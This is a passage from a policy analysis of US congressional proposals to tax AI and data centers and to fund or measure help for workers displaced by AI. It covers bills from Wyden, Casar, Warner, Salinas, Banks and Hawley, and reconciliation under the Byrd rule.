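The token calculation applies when *T* is more than 1.5 times *R*, which might happen if a company gives away much of its AI. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $10 billion a year, mostly for a free chatbot, and earns $4 billion from AI services. Three percent of its revenue is $120 million and 2 percent of the token value is $200 million, so it owes $200 million. The token calculation addresses the same problem as Wyden's minimum for data centers that a company uses itself, but someone would have to set a market price for tokens that nobody buys.

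Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, a company that deploys a model anyone can download and run would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax officials would then have to determine whether AI or something else led the company to employ fewer people, the same question that makes Transition Wages hard to administer.

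The rates would rise when unemployment passed 5 percent. Unlike the usual unemployment rate, Casar's measure also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there are no jobs for them, so it would include some of the discouraged graduates whom Wyden's triggers for extended benefits miss. It would still leave out people who had settled for lesser jobs.

In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar argues that the tax would also slow job losses, but the effect would be small at these rates. If an insurer can replace a claims clerk with a $10,000 AI service and gain about $74,000 a year, a 3 percent tax adds at most about $300 to the price. The jobs program is the stronger part of the proposal, since it would directly increase the demand for workers. But it would need time to choose projects and hire people, so laid-off workers would still depend on unemployment benefits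 in the meantime.

Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts would go further and guarantee everyone a job. Her resolution calls for locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Full-time work at that wage comes to $52,000 a year, so a million jobs would cost $52 billion in wages alone. The number of applicants could be much higher than the number of unemployed people, because many workers who earn less than $25 an hour would want to switch. But the resolution only states a position, so passing it would not create the program.

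### Data center bills without money for displaced workers

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in July. Like Wyden's tax draft, it would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers. It exempts buildings with one of the two highest ratings under LEED, a green building standard. The deduction could be worth about $104 million to the owner of a data center with $4 billion of servers, so many owners might pay for certification to keep it. The bill would then lead to greener buildings but raise less revenue than it would without the exemption.

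The other half of the bill would require operators of data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use and details of their backup generators every year. They could not use confidentiality agreements with a town or a utility to hide this information. An operator that knowingly failed to report could pay up to $100,000 a day. The reports would help residents decide whether to accept a data center, but the bill would not help people who lose their jobs. Warner has also suggested a tax to pay for retraining, but S. 5054 does not include one.

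Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed her tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in August. It would apply to data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, Thomson Reuters reports. A site that drew 1 megawatt all year would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so operators just above the threshold would owe roughly $88,000 a year. The money would go to affordable housing, public lands, hazardous waste cleanup, clean energy, and roads and bridges, according to Salinas' *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026). Some of that spending would create jobs, but displaced workers would not get priority for them.

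### Bills to count the jobs AI affects

The bipartisan bills would mostly fill gaps in federal data. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, are the main supporters of the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, create a research hub at the Labor Department, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the bill would also have the government study a rapid retraining program for workers displaced by AI.

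According to Congress.wiki's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, employers would have to estimate the percentage of layoffs that AI caused. Even an honest employer could find this difficult. The call center that cut 30 jobs because of new software and fewer calls could defend any answer from 60 to 67 percent. An employer that wanted to avoid bad publicity could choose a lower figure, and the government would have little evidence to challenge it.

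Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, joined Warner in November 2025 to introduce the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on how AI had affected their staffing. The reports would cover layoffs and jobs that employers had decided not to refill because of AI. Including the unfilled jobs makes the bill unusually relevant to the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which researchers trace to slower hiring. A House bill introduced in June has the same title (*AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2026).

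Companies might be as reluctant to blame AI in these reports as they were on New York's layoff notices. A separate Warner bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, would make participation voluntary, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Voluntary reports would be cheaper to collect but less representative, since companies with bad news could choose not to report.

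None of these bills would pay benefits, but they could help Wyden's because officials would need data on shrinking occupations to decide who should get Transition Wages. The most useful change for that purpose might be to have employers add workers' occupations to the wage records they already file. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, suggested this at a Senate hearing in July, according to CQ Roll Call. With those records, states could see whether claims clerks were finding other clerk jobs, and wouldn't have to ask any company why it cut jobs.

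A bipartisan bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give employers a tax credit for training their staff to use AI. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) puts the credit at 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year. An employer would reach the limit after spending about $8,300 on one person. The credit could help a clerk keep a job that is changing, but it would not help one who has already lost a job and has no employer to claim it. The government would also pay for some training that companies would have provided anyway.

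### Where Democrats disagree

Democrats agree more about benefits than about taxes. Wyden and Kelly want the same minimum replacement rate and number of weeks of benefits, and the party's Senate leader co-sponsored Wyden's workers bill. Wyden's release lists no co-sponsors for the tax draft. Elizabeth Warren, who also co-sponsored the workers bill, has proposed a different tax, on the energy data centers use.

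NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches in August. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants to strip data centers of tax breaks and make them pay for the power grid upgrades they need. Representative Ro Khanna of California would let local governments block projects that do not bring local investment. Gallego, Khanna and Kelly are all possible presidential candidates, so each has a reason to put forward his own plan before 2028.

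Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has proposed a one-time tax that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay in shares. The government would own half of each company and use the returns to pay dividends to the public and fund social programs. Like Kelly's fund, the tax would raise the most if AI were very profitable. It would raise little if the companies failed, even if their customers had already laid off workers.

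Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York differ most sharply from Wyden because they want a moratorium on data center construction until the country has safeguards for AI. Wyden does not intend his tax to stop construction, and he needs new data centers to increase its revenue. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, an environmental group, told NOTUS that taxes alone would be "completely inadequate" for the energy and environmental problems behind local opposition. That is a reasonable criticism on electricity and water, but a moratorium would not provide income to unemployed workers.

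Polls do not settle which tax Democrats should choose. Ramzanali cites a poll by Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers. This is better evidence of support for a tax on employers, which Wyden has not proposed, than for his tax on data center operators.

### What Republicans and the White House support

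Republicans have shown more interest in measuring AI's effects on workers than in expanding benefits. Banks, who chaired the July hearing, said there that labor statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing". He described better data as a first step toward helping workers learn new skills. Two more Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, co-sponsor Banks's bill. Hawley is more worried about job losses. When he introduced his bill, he said that AI was already replacing American workers, and the response he proposed in it was also disclosure.

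*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, called for faster construction of data centers and for a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs, much like the one in Banks's bill. It also told the department to use existing discretionary money to retrain workers displaced by AI, where appropriate. That overlaps with the aim of Transition Wages, but the plan did not propose a new benefit, a higher replacement rate or a tax on AI. Trump also signed the 2025 law that made bonus depreciation permanent, a change Wyden would reverse for data centers.

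Republicans and Democrats have some room to agree on raising taxes on data centers. Representative Mary Miller, an Illinois Republican, has introduced a bill to deny federal tax benefits, including accelerated depreciation, to new data centers on farmland, according to PRIA. She aims to protect farms, and a developer could keep the benefits by building elsewhere. Even so, at least one Republican is willing to treat data centers differently from other investments, an approach that the Tax Foundation and the real estate industry oppose.

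The parties are closest to agreement on electricity costs. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built to serve them. Its supporters include the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the House had overwhelmingly passed legislation of this kind by mid-September. Because states would only have to consider the standard, it was easier to support than a federal tax.

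Trump's views on sharing AI's profits are less predictable than his party's. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI. Sanders's plan to take half of the largest companies goes much further. A president open to public ownership might accept some other way to raise money from AI, but interest in a stake is weak evidence that he would sign a tax to fund unemployment benefits.

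### After the midterms

Wyden's texts are still drafts, and the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If he files them in December, they will expire in less than a month. He would lose little by waiting to introduce them in the new Congress. Kelly, Casar, Warner and Banks will have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers unless Congress passes them first. Any bill that has passed only the House will need another House vote.

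The prospects of Wyden's proposals depend partly on which party wins each chamber in the midterm elections of November 3. A Democratic majority in the House could hold hearings on the proposals and pass them there. It could build on the House version of the 2025 bill, which Representative Don Beyer of Virginia sponsored. In the Senate, the majority party chairs the Finance Committee and decides which bills reach the floor. Most bills there also need 60 votes to end debate, so even a Democratic majority would need Republican support to pass the package as written.

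The president's veto is the larger obstacle. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A Democratic House could still bargain, for example by attaching a data bill or a small training program to spending legislation that both parties want to pass. The scholarship pilot in Wyden's Title III is a better candidate for this than Title I, which would change benefits in nearly every state.

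### What a simple majority could pass

Congress can avoid the 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation, a procedure for changing taxes and spending. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution with instructions to committees on what to change, and the Senate can then pass the resulting bill by a simple majority. Republicans used reconciliation for the 2025 tax law. The president can still veto the bill, so reconciliation would help Wyden most if Democrats held both chambers and the White House.

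The Senate's Byrd rule limits what such a bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The provision then needs 60 votes to stay in the bill. The next table shows how the rule would likely affect Wyden's package.

| Part | Effect on the federal budget | Would it qualify? |
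|---|---|---|
| Excise tax and withdrawal of tax breaks | Raises revenue | Very likely |
| Extended benefits, Transition Wages and jobseeker's allowance | Increase federal spending | Likely, if other provisions cover the long-term cost |
| Minimum amounts and weeks for regular benefits | Raise spending from state accounts | Uncertain |
| A stricter test of who is an employee | Small compared with its effect on labor law | Probably not |

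Democrats used reconciliation to extend the pandemic unemployment programs in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, which is a good precedent for the federal benefits. National minimum standards might not qualify for reconciliation, however. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that a $15 minimum wage proposed for the same bill did not qualify, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would change federal spending and revenue.

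Regular unemployment benefits are more closely tied to the budget than the minimum wage is. State unemployment taxes and benefits pass through the federal Unemployment Trust Fund, so they count in the federal budget even though states control them. But the minimums in the Senate draft are conditions that state laws must meet, and opponents could argue that the draft's main purpose is to regulate states. Democrats could reduce this risk by offering federal money to states that adopt the higher benefits, but some states would then refuse.

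Reconciliation would also link Wyden's two drafts. Under the Byrd rule, senators can object to a provision that would increase the deficit after the period the bill covers, usually ten years, unless other provisions in the same title offset the increase. A permanent jobseeker's allowance would therefore need permanent funding in its own title. Ending bonus depreciation would be a poor choice, because the Tax Foundation estimates that doing so under Warner's bill would start to lose revenue in 2034. The excise tax would work better, provided its revenue kept up with the cost of the benefits. Without permanent funding, Congress could set the benefits to expire, as it did with the pandemic programs.

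If Democrats had to wait until 2029, Wyden would have to postpone the January 1, 2028, deadline for states. A recession could bring some of his ideas into law sooner. In March 2020, a Republican-controlled Senate voted 96 to 0 to pass the CARES Act, which included the $600 supplement and benefits for gig workers. Republicans who oppose a permanent expansion might again vote for temporary help if unemployment rose sharply. States would then have to set up new programs during the surge in claims, the situation that Wyden's automatic triggers are meant to prevent.
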